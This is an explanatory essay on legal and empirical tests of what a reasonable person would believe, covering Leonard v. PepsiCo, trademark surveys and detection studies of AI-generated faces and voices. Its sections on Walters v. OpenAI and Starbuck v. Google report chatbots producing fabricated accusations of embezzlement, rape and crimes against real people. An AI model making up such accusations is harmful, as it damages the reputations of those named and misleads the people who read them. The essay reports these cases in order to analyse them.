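Judge Kimba Wood granted summary judgment to PepsiCo, partly because she found that no reasonable, objective person would have understood the commercial as an offer. Most of her reasons came from the commercial itself. She thought the boy could "barely be trusted with the keys to his parents' car", that no school would provide landing space for a student's jet, and that $700,000 for a fighter plane was too good to be true. She also cited a Marine Corps web page, according to which the Harrier's mission is to attack and destroy targets on the ground.

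Leonard had argued that a jury should decide, and that it should include young, adventurous members of the "Pepsi Generation". He cited an appeal court's remark that federal judges come from a "narrow segment" of American society. Wood replied that the remark came from a sexual harassment case, which depended on subtle signals between colleagues, and that courts commonly decide how a reasonable person would have understood something. Her reply doesn't quite answer Leonard's objection that she might see the commercial differently from the people it was aimed at. *How Do People Come to Judge What Is "Reasonable"?* offers some theoretical support for his objection, since it treats judgments of reasonableness as a product of people's social circumstances.

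Wood also refused to let Leonard gather more evidence. Leonard wanted to know how PepsiCo had expected viewers to understand the commercial, including any test-marketing results, and whether anyone else had tried to collect points for a jet. Wood held that the company's expectations were irrelevant, and that even if others had taken the commercial for an offer, this "does not render that belief any more or less reasonable". PepsiCo had later changed the commercial to require 700,000,000 points for the jet, and then added "Just Kidding". Leonard saw this as an admission that people might believe the original, but Wood thought the company might have feared frivolous lawsuits from unreasonable people.

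Few people would dispute the result, and Leonard would have lost anyway, because Wood also ruled that advertisements generally aren't offers and that the parties had no signed written contract. But her reasoning about other viewers would apply equally to a case where the answer was much less obvious. If a survey had found that 40% of teenagers thought the jet was on offer, she would apparently have considered it irrelevant.

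### A chatbot's false accusation

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in May 2025, a Georgia court applied a similar test to a chatbot's false statement. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT's output included a made-up accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the foundation, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

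Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the claim in January 2024. Her decision contained no detailed explanation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*. After discovery, she granted summary judgment to OpenAI. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that a defamation plaintiff in Georgia must show that people could have "reasonably understood" the statement as describing actual facts about him. Cason ruled that "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" could not have understood it that way.

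She had much more evidence about the reader than Wood had allowed in Leonard's case. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman quotes her finding that Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses" and had seen repeated disclaimers. According to AEI, a think tank, ChatGPT had also warned him during the conversation that it couldn't open his link to the complaint and had no information from the period when the complaint was filed. The ABA Journal reported that an expert for OpenAI testified about these and other warning signs. Riehl worked out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

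The ruling's reference audience was a hypothetical reader "in Riehl's position," who would have shared much of his knowledge. Riehl was unusually well placed to judge the output because he sat on the foundation's board and was used to ChatGPT's mistakes. Using that audience makes sense if he was the only person who read the output, but the ruling is poor evidence of what a student with no connection to the foundation would have believed.

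The reasonable-reader standard also allows "time for reflection", according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, and Cason held that a user like Riehl would not have believed the output without trying to verify it. Asking a panel for its opinion immediately after it reads the output would therefore measure something different. To get closer to Cason's standard, a researcher could give people an hour and internet access, though some would probably neither reflect on the output nor check it.

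Walters objected to the weight placed on disclaimers. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …". The comparison is good because people do believe gossips who talk like that. Even Goldman, who thought the lawsuit was terrible, points out that if such disclaimers defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind have no future. Researchers could test whether a routine disclaimer stops people from believing a specific accusation. The Carter experiments, in which many warned viewers still found the official guilty, give some reason to doubt that it does.

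A Delaware court was more cautious about disclaimers in July 2026. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements that he says its AI tools made up, including accusations of rape and a criminal record. Google argued that its accuracy warnings meant no reasonable person could have relied on the statements. Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss the case because the court didn't yet know what the warnings said, how prominent they were or whether the people who looked up Starbuck had seen them. An evaluator would need the same information to reproduce the setting in an experiment.

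Google presented *Walters* as a two-part test of whether a reasonable reader would have been misled and whether the actual reader believed the statement. Adams noted that Delaware law doesn't require proof of the actual reader's belief. A recipient's disbelief counted heavily against Walters, but it would not by itself defeat a claim in Delaware.

### Average, ideal or a mixture

Lawyers disagree about what the reasonable person is supposed to represent. Reasonableness is central to the law of civil wrongs, yet Jaeger (2021) writes in *The Empirical Reasonable Person* that "there is no consensus as to its definition". On the statistical view, what is common is reasonable, so a reasonable person would believe the councillor's picture if most ordinary viewers would. On the prescriptive view, what is good is reasonable, so the test is whether a viewer who took proper care would believe it.

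The statistical view fits the harm better, since the councillor's reputation depends on what people actually conclude, even if they are careless. Researchers can also observe what people conclude. In *Interpreting a Contract*, Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues apply similar thinking to contracts, suggesting that courts survey consumers and adopt the meaning that a clear majority accepts. The main objection is that common mistakes would then count as reasonable. If most people believed every screenshot they saw, anyone who posted an obvious parody could be liable because the audience hadn't looked carefully.

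The prescriptive view avoids this and gives readers a reason to check. But nobody can observe an ideal reader, so judges must decide how much care to expect, and they may expect as much as they would take themselves. The prescriptive view can also leave victims without a remedy when many people believe a fake that they should have recognized.

In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) ran experiments to find out how ordinary people apply the word "reasonable". Their judgments reflected both what they thought was common (a statistical standard) and what they thought was good (a prescriptive one). Tobia concluded that people use a hybrid of the two, and argued that this hybrid is also the best general theory of reasonableness.

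The experiments are evidence of how people use the word "reasonable". They are weaker evidence for legal theory, because a court could have good reasons to use the word differently from the public. *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* (Tobia, 2026) reviews later studies and finds that the hybrid account still does better than two rivals. One rival holds that people intuitively weigh costs against benefits, and the other that they apply a demanding moral standard.

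A court in a deepfake case has to decide what someone would believe. If the hybrid account applies to that question, the reasonable viewer is somewhat more careful than average but less careful than a forensic expert. The reasonable person in Wood and Cason seems to fit this description. Wood's reasonable viewer knows that commercials exaggerate, and Cason's reasonable reader heeds warnings and checks surprising claims, but neither needs specialist skills.

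How much a panel could contribute depends on how this dispute is resolved. A large enough panel drawn from the right audience could replace the judge's guess on the statistical view, but it would be almost irrelevant on the prescriptive view. A hybrid standard would need a panel to find out how people normally respond and someone else to decide how much more care to demand of them.

### Guessing what other people think

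Judges and jurors don't have to share the audience's reaction if they can estimate it accurately, but there is evidence that their own reactions distort their estimates.

In *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008), lay people and judges read scenarios based on insurance disputes that had divided the courts. The lay participants disagreed about whether the events fell within the contract's wording. Yet people in both groups overestimated how many others shared their reading, an error psychologists call false consensus bias. A larger replication found the bias again among ordinary readers, but its strength varied between contexts for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

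People can reasonably treat their own reaction as evidence of how others will react, but they may give it too much weight. Summary judgment seems especially vulnerable to this mistake. Wood quoted a rule that judges may decide a contract's meaning if the words and actions are so clear that "reasonable people could not differ". A judge with false consensus bias would underestimate how often reasonable people disagree and keep too many cases from a jury. Solan and colleagues studied contract wording, so applying their findings to pictures or chatbots is an inference, but there is no obvious reason for judges to be better at predicting reactions to deepfakes.

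People seem to project their own conduct onto others, as well as their opinions. Jurors in a negligence case are supposed to compare the defendant with a reasonably prudent person, but Simpson, Alicke and colleagues (2020) found in *The reasonably prudent person, or me?* that people tend to judge others by what they would have done themselves. *The Reasonable Person Standard*, a review article, finds that reliance on the self "dominates" consideration of the reasonable person in negligence, self-defence and provocation.

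These findings mostly concern what someone should have done and apply less directly to what someone would have believed. But the two questions overlap whenever a court expects readers to check what they're told. A judge who verifies everything a chatbot tells her may consider it unreasonable not to, while a judge who relies on it for restaurant bookings and medical advice might be more forgiving of someone who didn't check.

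### How repeatable the answer is

Courts don't report how often they misjudge what a reasonable person would believe. To estimate how reliable their judgments are, someone would have to give the same case to several judges independently, and courts don't do this with real cases. Solan and colleagues used insurance disputes in which courts had disagreed about similar wording. Because they chose the disputes for that disagreement, the examples show that it happens but not how common it is.

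Judges who rely on their own reactions will often disagree when the audience itself is divided. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of the relevant audience would take the councillor's picture for a photograph, and that each judge reports their own reaction. Two judges drawn at random from this audience would agree only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If 95% of the audience would react the same way, they would agree about 90% of the time. A random panel of 100 people would be much more reliable in the 60% case, since a majority of the panel would take the picture for a photograph about 97% of the time.

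This is probably too harsh on judges, who hear arguments from both sides and try to set their own reactions aside. But it suggests that a single judge is adequate for a case like the fighter jet one and unreliable when the audience is divided. Jurors bring more points of view, but a jury of twelve doesn't provide twelve independent measurements, because its members discuss the case until enough of them agree.

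Courts also give only a yes-or-no answer. Neither Wood nor Cason had to estimate what share of people would be misled, so an evaluator can't use their decisions to compare two commercials or to check whether a new version of ChatGPT misleads fewer readers. Courts are too slow for a platform that has 48 hours to remove a fake intimate image. Leonard waited three years for a decision, largely because of arguments about where to hold the case, and Starbuck's case took nine months just to get past the motion to dismiss.

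### Setting a norm

Many lawyers would reply that courts use the reasonable person to decide which beliefs the law should protect. If PepsiCo had to give a jet to everyone who took its joke seriously, advertisers would have to write for their most literal-minded viewers. On this view, the test sets a standard, as a speed limit does, so there may be no true percentage for a judge to get wrong.

This is right about part of the test, since no experiment can determine how much checking a reader owes to the person a chatbot has accused. But judges also make predictions when they set norms. Cason's statement that a user like Riehl would not have believed the output without checking is at least partly a claim about how such people behave, and it could be false. The test under the TAKE IT DOWN Act is even less prescriptive. A very careful viewer still can't tell a good enough forgery from an authentic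 picture, and how good the forgery has to be depends on human eyesight.

Defenders of the test can also argue that appeals and precedent make it more consistent. Judges usually have to give reasons, which the losing side can challenge and later courts can follow or reject. A panel's percentage comes without reasons. Lawyers can also question the people who actually saw an output, as they did with Riehl, whereas a panel consists of substitutes for those people.

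Appeals don't always provide an independent check on a judge's finding about what a reasonable person would believe. In *John D.R. Leonard v. Pepsico, Inc* (2000), the Second Circuit upheld the decision "for substantially the reasons stated in Judge Wood's opinion". The appeal judges had read her reasons first, so their agreement isn't a second, independent measurement. In *Walters*, Cason also found that OpenAI wasn't at fault and that Walters had no recoverable damages. Either finding alone was enough to defeat his claim, so an appeal court could have upheld the result without deciding whether Cason was right about the reasonable reader.

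Precedent can make courts consistent without making them accurate about what readers believe, especially when the audience is changing. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, suggests that the reasoning in *Walters* may become harder to defend as people trust AI more and check it less, regardless of disclaimers. Riehl's exchange with ChatGPT took place in 2023, when a journalist could be expected to know that chatbots made things up. A court that adopted Cason's reasonable reader in 2030 would rely on an estimate of how people read chatbot output when the technology was new.

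## Consumer surveys as evidence that people are misled

Judge Wood refused to consider how other viewers had understood Pepsi's commercial, but American judges routinely consider such evidence in trademark and false-advertising cases, usually in the form of a survey. A trademark is a name or sign that buyers use to recognize whose product they are looking at, and a rival infringes it by using something so similar that buyers are likely to be confused. False-advertising cases often depend on whether an advert leaves buyers with a false belief about the product. In both kinds of case, the court needs to know what an audience believes, so the parties hire experts to survey a sample of that audience.

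*Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a chapter in the current edition of federal judges' reference manual on scientific evidence, explains how to assess these surveys. According to the guide, it was unsettled sixty years ago whether courts could accept surveys at all. Since then, several courts have treated a plaintiff's failure to commission one as a sign that the results would have been unfavourable.

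### Choosing the people and what they see

The expert first defines the population, which serves as the survey's reference audience. In a trademark case, this is usually the people who might buy the product. In a case about software that police departments use for digital evidence, one expert should have surveyed people in law enforcement who might buy it, but instead surveyed people who used photographs in police work and had no say in buying the software.

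Leaving out a relevant group is a more serious mistake than including too many kinds of people, because the expert can't recover the missing answers but can pick out the relevant ones from a broader sample if there are enough of them. Diamond and colleagues describe a survey on whether people recognised a running shoe's design, which sampled spectators and participants at running events. These people probably knew far more about shoes than ordinary buyers, so the survey would have overstated recognition, and nobody could say by how much.

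Screening questions can also spoil the sample. A researcher testing whether people confuse Sunshine orange juice with Sun Time can ask which brands they buy, but asking whether they buy Sunshine would remind them of the name.

Most experts now recruit from commercial online panels, whose members sign up to take surveys for payment. Bots get into some of these panels, and even without bots, the panels aren't random samples of the public. Diamond and colleagues think the panels are generally good enough for comparing two randomly assigned groups, but weaker for estimating what share of a population holds a belief. The comparison can still give a wrong result if panel members react differently from everyone else. That seems a real risk with deepfakes, since people who take surveys online may have seen more of them.

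A survey should present its material much as buyers would see or hear it. A court accepted a telephone survey on whether people confused a restaurant called McBagel's with McDonald's, partly because the case involved radio advertising. A telephone survey would not work for a dispute about packaging, because respondents could not see the package.

### Wording the questions

Survey answers can differ greatly depending on whether respondents choose from a list (a closed question) or use their own words (an open question). When researchers asked what children most need to learn to prepare them for life, 62% of respondents chose "to think for themselves" from a list of five options, but only 5% gave that answer without the list.

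The options can also suggest an answer. A shampoo commercial reported tests with more than 900 women, and a competitor complained that it implied each woman had compared several brands, when each had tried only one. In its survey, the competitor asked how many different brands each woman had tried, with the options one, two, three, four, and five or more. Four of the five options supported the competitor's case, and 95% of those who answered chose one of those four. Diamond and colleagues point out that removing the list would not have been enough, because the phrase "how many different brands" already suggests more than one.

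Yes-or-no questions are biased toward "yes" because some people agree with whatever the question asserts. Across several studies, this inflated agreement by about 10%. Offering "don't know" as an explicit option reduces guessing, but it also lets people who do have an opinion avoid giving it.

### The Eveready and Squirt formats

Trademark lawyers' standard questionnaires come from two disputes in the 1970s. In the first, Union Carbide, which made Eveready batteries, sued a company selling lamps and bulbs under the name Ever-Ready. Interviewers showed people the lamp and asked who they thought put it out, why they thought so, and what else the same company put out. Only 0.6% named Union Carbide, but 54.6% named products such as batteries. The trial judge rejected the survey. In 1976 an appeals court accepted it, because buyers can associate a product with a single source without knowing that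 source's name.

Jerre Swann, a retired trademark lawyer, calls Union Carbide's lamp survey the courts' gold standard in The Trademark Reporter (2023) but thinks it substantially overstated confusion. Eveready was so dominant in batteries that the name "Ever-Ready" might have made people say "batteries" whoever they thought had made the lamp. Similarly, when General Motors sued a boatbuilder called Cadillac, its interviewers asked people what else the maker of the boats produced, and they said cars. The lamp survey had no control group, so nobody knows how many of the 54.6% were answering by association.

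The other format comes from the Eighth Circuit's *Squirtco v. Seven-Up Company Usa* (1980). SquirtCo, which sold a grapefruit drink called Squirt, sued Seven-Up over a lemonade called Quirst. In Chicago, interviewers played 152 women radio adverts for Squirt, Quirst, a disinfectant and a cheese, then asked whether the same company or different companies put out the two drinks. In Phoenix, where Quirst had been on sale for about six weeks, they played no adverts and asked the same question of 476 women who had bought soft drinks that day.

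| | Same company | Different companies | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 34% | 55% | 11% |
| Phoenix | 23% | 34% | 43% |

Far more people in Phoenix than in Chicago said they didn't know. Among those who chose an answer, 38% in Chicago and 41% in Phoenix said "same company", so the lower overall figure in Phoenix doesn't support Seven-Up's argument that people were learning to tell the drinks apart.

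Swann recommends the Eveready format when people know the older brand well enough for a similar name to bring it to mind. The Squirt format suits less familiar brands that shoppers could compare in the marketplace. According to Isaacson and Botner, scholars and courts disagree about whether Eveready works for brands that aren't well known. Squirt has the more obvious weakness, because naming both brands can suggest a connection that respondents wouldn't otherwise have made. One survey asked whether the people behind the King Kong films had approved the Donkey Kong game, and a court called this "an obvious leading question".

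Seven-Up also commissioned a study in Phoenix, where interviewers asked people who had just bought soft drinks to recall, without looking, which brand they had. Of the 70 who said Squirt, three (4.3%) had Quirst. Seven-Up preferred to divide by all 175 shoppers in the comparison, which gives 1.7%. Both figures are far below SquirtCo's 23%, but the studies measured different mistakes, since a shopper can believe that one company makes both drinks and still pick up the right bottle.

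### The control group and the net rate

A control group, like the one in the Carter experiments, shows how many people would make the mistake even without the disputed feature, because they already held the belief, guessed, or followed a hint in the question. The expert randomly assigns respondents to the two groups, so the difference between them, called the net rate, reflects the effect of the disputed feature, apart from chance.

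Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competitor accuses a vitamin drink's advert of implying that the drink prevents colds. An expert shows the advert to 200 people and the same advert without the disputed sentence to another 200. In the test group, 64 people (32%) say that the drink prevents colds, compared with 28 (14%) in the control group. The net rate is 18 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval is approximately

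0.18 ± 1.96 × √(0.32 × 0.68/200 + 0.14 × 0.86/200) = 0.18 ± 0.08.

The interval therefore runs from about 10 to 26 points. With 50 people in each group, it would run from about 2 to 34, which would leave a judge with little idea of the size of the effect. The calculation covers only chance variation, not errors from a bad question or the wrong population, and it is approximate for a volunteer panel.

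An evaluator should use the 32% to report how many people hold the false belief after seeing the advert, and the 18 points to judge how much extra error the sentence caused. The 18 points are a net figure, because the sentence might make a few people more sceptical while misleading others.

Diamond and colleagues recommend a control that keeps as much of the original as possible but leaves out the feature under test. If the control for the vitamin drink showed someone throwing away their tissues, it might imply the same claim, which would make the net rate too low. One court noted that a control product was "arguably more infringing than" the product in dispute. If the control were a blank screen with the drink's name, the net rate would include the effect of everything else in the advert, such as an actor in a white coat.

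A control also reduces the damage from leading questions, since both groups answer the same ones. Diamond and colleagues say that the wording alone then can't explain a difference between the groups. That seems right, but the wording could still make the difference larger. A question about colds might lead people to find a meaning in the disputed sentence that they would have missed while watching television.

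### Turning answers into a count

Someone has to sort the answers to open questions into categories. Academic researchers usually have several people do this independently, without knowing the hypothesis. Experts in lawsuits often skip this precaution for simple questions, since the court and the other side can read the raw answers. In a case between Coca-Cola and Tropicana, Coca-Cola's expert reported that 43% of respondents thought a commercial portrayed Tropicana's juice as fresh-squeezed. The judge counted the answers himself and got no more than 15%. An appeals court later reversed his decision on other grounds.

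The trial judge in the Squirt case also did his own count of the survey responses. Of the 110 people in Phoenix who said "same company", he kept only the 61 whose reasons showed confusion. He then added 53 who had said "different companies" but whose reasons, in his view, showed confusion. This gave him 114 people, or 24%, compared with the original 23%. But nearly half of his 114 were not among the original 110, so the similar totals don't support either count.

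### What percentage is enough

No fixed percentage decides these cases. The Eighth Circuit held that a survey figure of about 25% was enough to support an inference of likely confusion. It cited an earlier case with a figure of 15%, in which a restaurant called Sign of the Beefeater had reminded people of the gin. Another court gave some weight to 11.4%. A figure of 7.6% counted against Kraft when it tried to stop a rival from selling a dressing called Yogowhip, which Kraft claimed people would confuse with Miracle Whip.

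These figures aren't really comparable, because some include errors that subtracting a control group's rate would have removed. In a 2009 dispute between two makers of sports nutrition products, 51.9% of the test group were confused, but so were 26.5% of the control group. The net rate was 25.4 percentage points, about half of what a survey without a control would have reported. By the same reasoning, the 15% in the Beefeater case could have been mostly noise.

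Courts also weigh the survey with other evidence. In the Squirt case, the trial judge considered how similar the names sounded, how directly the drinks competed and how little care people take when buying something cheap. The Eighth Circuit upheld his finding because it wasn't clearly wrong, though it said it might well have decided differently itself. The survey percentage in a successful case is therefore weak evidence of a threshold for how many people must be misled.

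The percentage also leaves out how sure people are. Beebe, Germano and colleagues (2023) write in *Consumer Uncertainty in Trademark Law* that surveys can decide trademark disputes. In a commentary on this work, Beebe and colleagues object that the leading survey formats test whether consumers hold a belief but not how strongly they hold it. If a quarter of shoppers vaguely suspect that two drinks are related, they may buy quite differently than if they were certain.

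### The Federal Trade Commission's test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, often decides what an advert means without a survey. The FTC (1983) described its approach in a letter to Congress, from which two commissioners dissented. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product. The agency doesn't have to show that anyone was deceived. It formally adopted this approach in a 1984 case, according to a Justice Department brief.

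If an advert makes a claim outright, the FTC treats the words as establishing its meaning. It can often identify an implied claim from the advert itself. When it can't, it requires other evidence that reasonable consumers would draw the implication, such as expert opinion, consumer testimony or a copy test, in which researchers show people an advert and ask what it communicated. Diamond and colleagues add that the agency has long wanted copy tests with closed questions to include a control, but has not specified what kind.

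One case in the statement closely resembles the problem of unlabelled AI images. FTC lawyers accused a company of selling unmarked craft items in Alaska that buyers would wrongly assume native Alaskans had made by hand. The commission dismissed the complaint because the lawyers hadn't shown that buyers assumed this, and it refused to infer the belief from the items alone.

The FTC's threshold is a "significant minority of reasonable consumers", with no set percentage. A seller isn't liable just because a few people think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A copy test can count the people who hold such a belief, but it can't determine whether they are reasonable, so the commissioners must judge that. Even so, this standard gives survey evidence more influence than Wood did.

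When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC judges the advert by its effect on an ordinary member of that group. If a supposed cure is marketed to terminally ill people, that person may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims. A prescription drug advert aimed at doctors has to mislead someone with a doctor's knowledge. The EU's guidelines on deep fakes are broader, because misleading a vulnerable part of a general audience may be enough. Under the FTC's approach, elderly people who saw an advert aimed at everyone would normally count only as part of the significant minority.

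The statement also gives disclaimers less weight than the ruling in *Walters* did. Fine print may not correct a misleading claim, and accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline.

### Surveys paid for by one side

The party that commissions a survey usually wants a particular answer and may be able to hide an unfavourable result. Experts often run a small pilot to check their questions. If a consultant who won't testify runs the pilot, it is unclear whether the lawyers must disclose the results. A court could therefore see a favourable survey without learning about an unfavourable pilot.

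Even a survey commissioned by one party is better evidence than the usual alternative, a handful of witnesses chosen by that party. Good experts don't tell respondents or interviewers who sponsored the survey or why, and the lawyers stay out of the fieldwork. The other side can inspect the questions and answers, which sometimes exposes careless work. In one case, the judge doubted that the expert had read the free-text answers, which included "cool" and "LOL".

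Judges can exclude a survey or give it little weight. They often have good reasons, but this discretion also lets them rely on their own intuitions instead. Every survey has some flaw, so a judge who is convinced that nobody would be confused can usually find a reason to discount it. The trial judge in the Ever-Ready case gave little if any weight to the lamp survey, which other courts then used as a model for decades.

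### Applying the method to generated media

Most of this procedure would work for a generated picture. An evaluator can define the audience in advance, conceal the purpose of the study, start with open questions and use a control group. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* has already extended the deception test to an advert's format, so the false belief can be about what kind of thing people are looking at, as when they mistake an advert for a news article. Mistaking a generated video for a recording would be a similar false belief.

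Asking residents "Who, if anyone, does this picture show?" roughly matches the Eveready format. Asking whether it shows the councillor is closer to the Squirt format and has the same weakness, because the question supplies the name.

Finding a control is harder when the question is whether a picture looks genuine. An expert can make a control by deleting a sentence from an advert or the cash from the councillor's picture. But if the whole picture is generated, removing any one part would not make it authentic. The researcher needs real photographs for comparison, and has to count how often people call those fake.

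A survey about the councillor could also do harm in a way that asking shoppers about soft drinks would not. If only his forty neighbours matter, a researcher could try to question all of them, but this would show an accusation of bribery to any who had missed it. The Carter experiments suggest that telling them it was fake might not undo the effect.

Trademark and advertising surveys test something that many buyers see in the same form, such as a label or a commercial, but an image generator or chatbot produces different outputs for different users. Surveying five hundred people about one picture could give a precise estimate for it, but that estimate might be badly wrong for the next picture from the same system. To assess the system, an evaluator would have to sample both its outputs and its audience, and calculate a confidence interval that reflects the variation in both.

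## Testing whether people can tell generated media from real

If 70% of a panel call a generated picture of a councillor a real photograph, the picture may be convincing, or the panel may call 70% of all pictures real. To find out which, researchers mix generated items with genuine ones, ask people to sort them, and compare how often they call each kind real.

### Sensitivity and response bias

The usual scoring comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse uncertain judgments. It needs two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of generated items that people call generated. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of real items that they call generated. The two scores are

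d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The theory assumes that each item gives the viewer some impression of fakeness, and that the viewer answers "generated" when this impression passes a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average impressions from generated and real items, in standard deviations. It is 0 if the viewer can't tell them apart at all. Response bias, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the two averages. With these formulas, a positive c means the viewer leans towards answering "real". Some researchers define a hit as answering "real" for a real item, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d' unchanged.

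Accuracy, the percentage of correct answers, mixes sensitivity with bias. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) tested two of the three people in the Czech Republic who routinely compare voices for criminal cases. Among other recordings, the examiners heard 16 genuine Czech sentences and 16 cloned entirely with the commercial service ElevenLabs.

| | Clones called fake | Genuine sentences called fake | Accuracy | d' | c |
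|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 4 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 63% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Examiner B | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 66% | 1.43 | −1.17 |

The d' and c values here include a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total because z is infinite at rates of 0 and 1.

The examiners were almost equally accurate, but A judged most of the clones genuine and B judged most of the genuine sentences cloned. If nine sentences in ten were genuine, the same error rates would give A an accuracy of about 93% and B about 38%. Accuracy also understates how well A could distinguish clones from genuine speech, since a listener with A's sensitivity and no bias would get about 74% right on an even mixture. Thirty-two sentences are too few for precise scores, and both examiners reported low certainty for nearly all their errors.

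### AI-made faces of strangers and celebrities

Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, used this scoring in four experiments. They gave ChatGPT real photographs and asked for a matching new image of each. They adjusted the colour and blur by hand so that participants couldn't use image quality to tell which images were real. In the first three experiments, participants judged about 100 faces, half of them real, and never saw both versions of the same face.

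| Experiment | People | Synthetic called synthetic | Real called synthetic | Mean d' | Mean c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fictional faces | 110 | 20% | 38% | −0.50 | 0.51 |
| 2. Celebrities | 115 | 32% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| 3. Celebrities, with reference photographs | 127 | 56% | 38% | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The percentages are estimates from a statistical model. For Experiment 2, they give

d' = z(0.32) − z(0.30) = −0.468 − (−0.524) ≈ 0.06

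c = −(−0.468 − 0.524) / 2 ≈ 0.50.

The published averages are 0.10 and 0.49. They differ slightly from values calculated from the average rates because Kramer and colleagues converted each participant's rates to z values before averaging. People identified about a third of the fake celebrity photographs, and they judged real photographs to be fake almost as often.

For fictional faces, d' was −0.50, which means that people called real photographs synthetic more often than they did the synthetic ones. Guessing would give a d' near zero, so a negative value this large suggests that participants noticed some difference between the two kinds of face and interpreted it backwards. The faces were distinguishable in the literal sense, but that wouldn't protect people from being deceived, because the difference made the synthetic faces more believable.

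In Experiment 3, each celebrity's picture appeared between two other photographs of the same person, both labelled as real. This raised the share of fakes that people caught from 32% to 56%, while their accuracy on real photographs fell from 70% to 62%. The reference photographs made people better at telling fakes from real photographs and removed most of their tendency to answer "real". Someone who doubts a picture of a celebrity can easily find such references online, but most people who scroll past it won't look for them.

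Experiment 4 removed the labels. Another 120 people saw three pictures of a celebrity and had to say which one was synthetic, or that all three were real. They were right 41% of the time. Kramer and colleagues compared this with the 25% expected from choosing at random among the four answers, which is an odd baseline because half the line-ups contained no fake. Anyone who always answered "all real" would have scored 50%.

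A better baseline accounts for how often participants answered "all real", which they did for half of the line-ups without a fake. If they couldn't detect the fakes, they would have given that answer equally often when one was present, and picked the right image by luck in a third of the remaining cases, or about 17% overall. They picked it 33% of the time, so they were probably better at detecting fakes than the 25% baseline suggests.

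Familiarity with a celebrity helped only a little. In Experiment 2, people at the top of the seven-point familiarity scale correctly accepted 79% of the real photographs, compared with 59% for people at the bottom, but caught only 29% of the fakes, compared with 34%. d' rose from about −0.2 to 0.25 and c from about 0.3 to 0.7, so familiarity made people slightly better at the task and also more inclined to answer "real". If this carries over to people one knows personally, the councillor's neighbours would recognise him at once but still be poor at telling whether the picture was a real photograph.

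### When a difference is small enough to ignore

Kramer and colleagues call the celebrity images indistinguishable from photographs partly because the average d' in Experiment 2 didn't differ significantly from zero (p = 0.098). The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the true value were zero. A high p-value can occur because there is no difference or because the experiment was too small or noisy to detect one.

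In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), 50 listeners tried to tell 40 cloned voices from 40 human ones. Their average d' was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.10, and the researchers concluded that the listeners had "no sensitivity". Six days later, another 50 people heard the same clones and human recordings, along with some other AI voices. This time the d' for the clones was 0.13, with a p-value of 0.018, which was statistically significant. The two estimates are almost the same, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the cloned voices are indistinguishable from human ones.

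An equivalence test is the right tool for supporting a claim that viewers can't tell generated media from real. The researcher first decides the largest d' that would count as negligible, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. An unbiased viewer with a d' of 0.30 would be right 56% of the time on an equal mix of real and generated items, so a researcher who considers that close enough to guessing could set the margin at ±0.30.

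In Experiment 2, the average was 0.10 and the t statistic (the average divided by its standard error) was 1.67, so the standard error was about 0.06. The two tests are

(0.10 + 0.30) / 0.06 ≈ 6.7

(0.30 − 0.10) / 0.06 ≈ 3.3.

Both results exceed 1.66, the critical value for 115 people at the usual 5% level, so the average d' is equivalent to zero within ±0.30. With a margin of ±0.10, the second result would be 0 and the test would not show equivalence. A quicter equivalent check is whether the 90% confidence interval, here about 0.00 to 0.20, lies inside the margin. The experiment therefore supports "nearly indistinguishable on average" if 0.30 is a sensible margin. Establishing equivalence within ±0.10 would take roughly 350 people, assuming that the true average is zero and individuals vary as much as they did here. The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the data, because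 otherwise it is easy to pick one that fits the result.

The average d' can also be near zero even when some people do well. The standard error implies that individual d' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.64. With 50 images of each kind, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only around 0.3. So some participants probably could tell the celebrity images apart, while others consistently got them backwards, which kept the average near zero. This matters for rules based on what a careful viewer could detect, because a platform that employs the better judges might catch many fakes that the average user would miss.

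People may also fail to use a difference that their brains register. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, listeners' neural responses to AI and human speech differed after brief training, but the listeners got no better at telling the two apart. An equivalence test on people's answers can therefore support a claim about what they would say or believe, but it can't establish that nobody could learn to detect the difference.

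### One item, two items or no question at all

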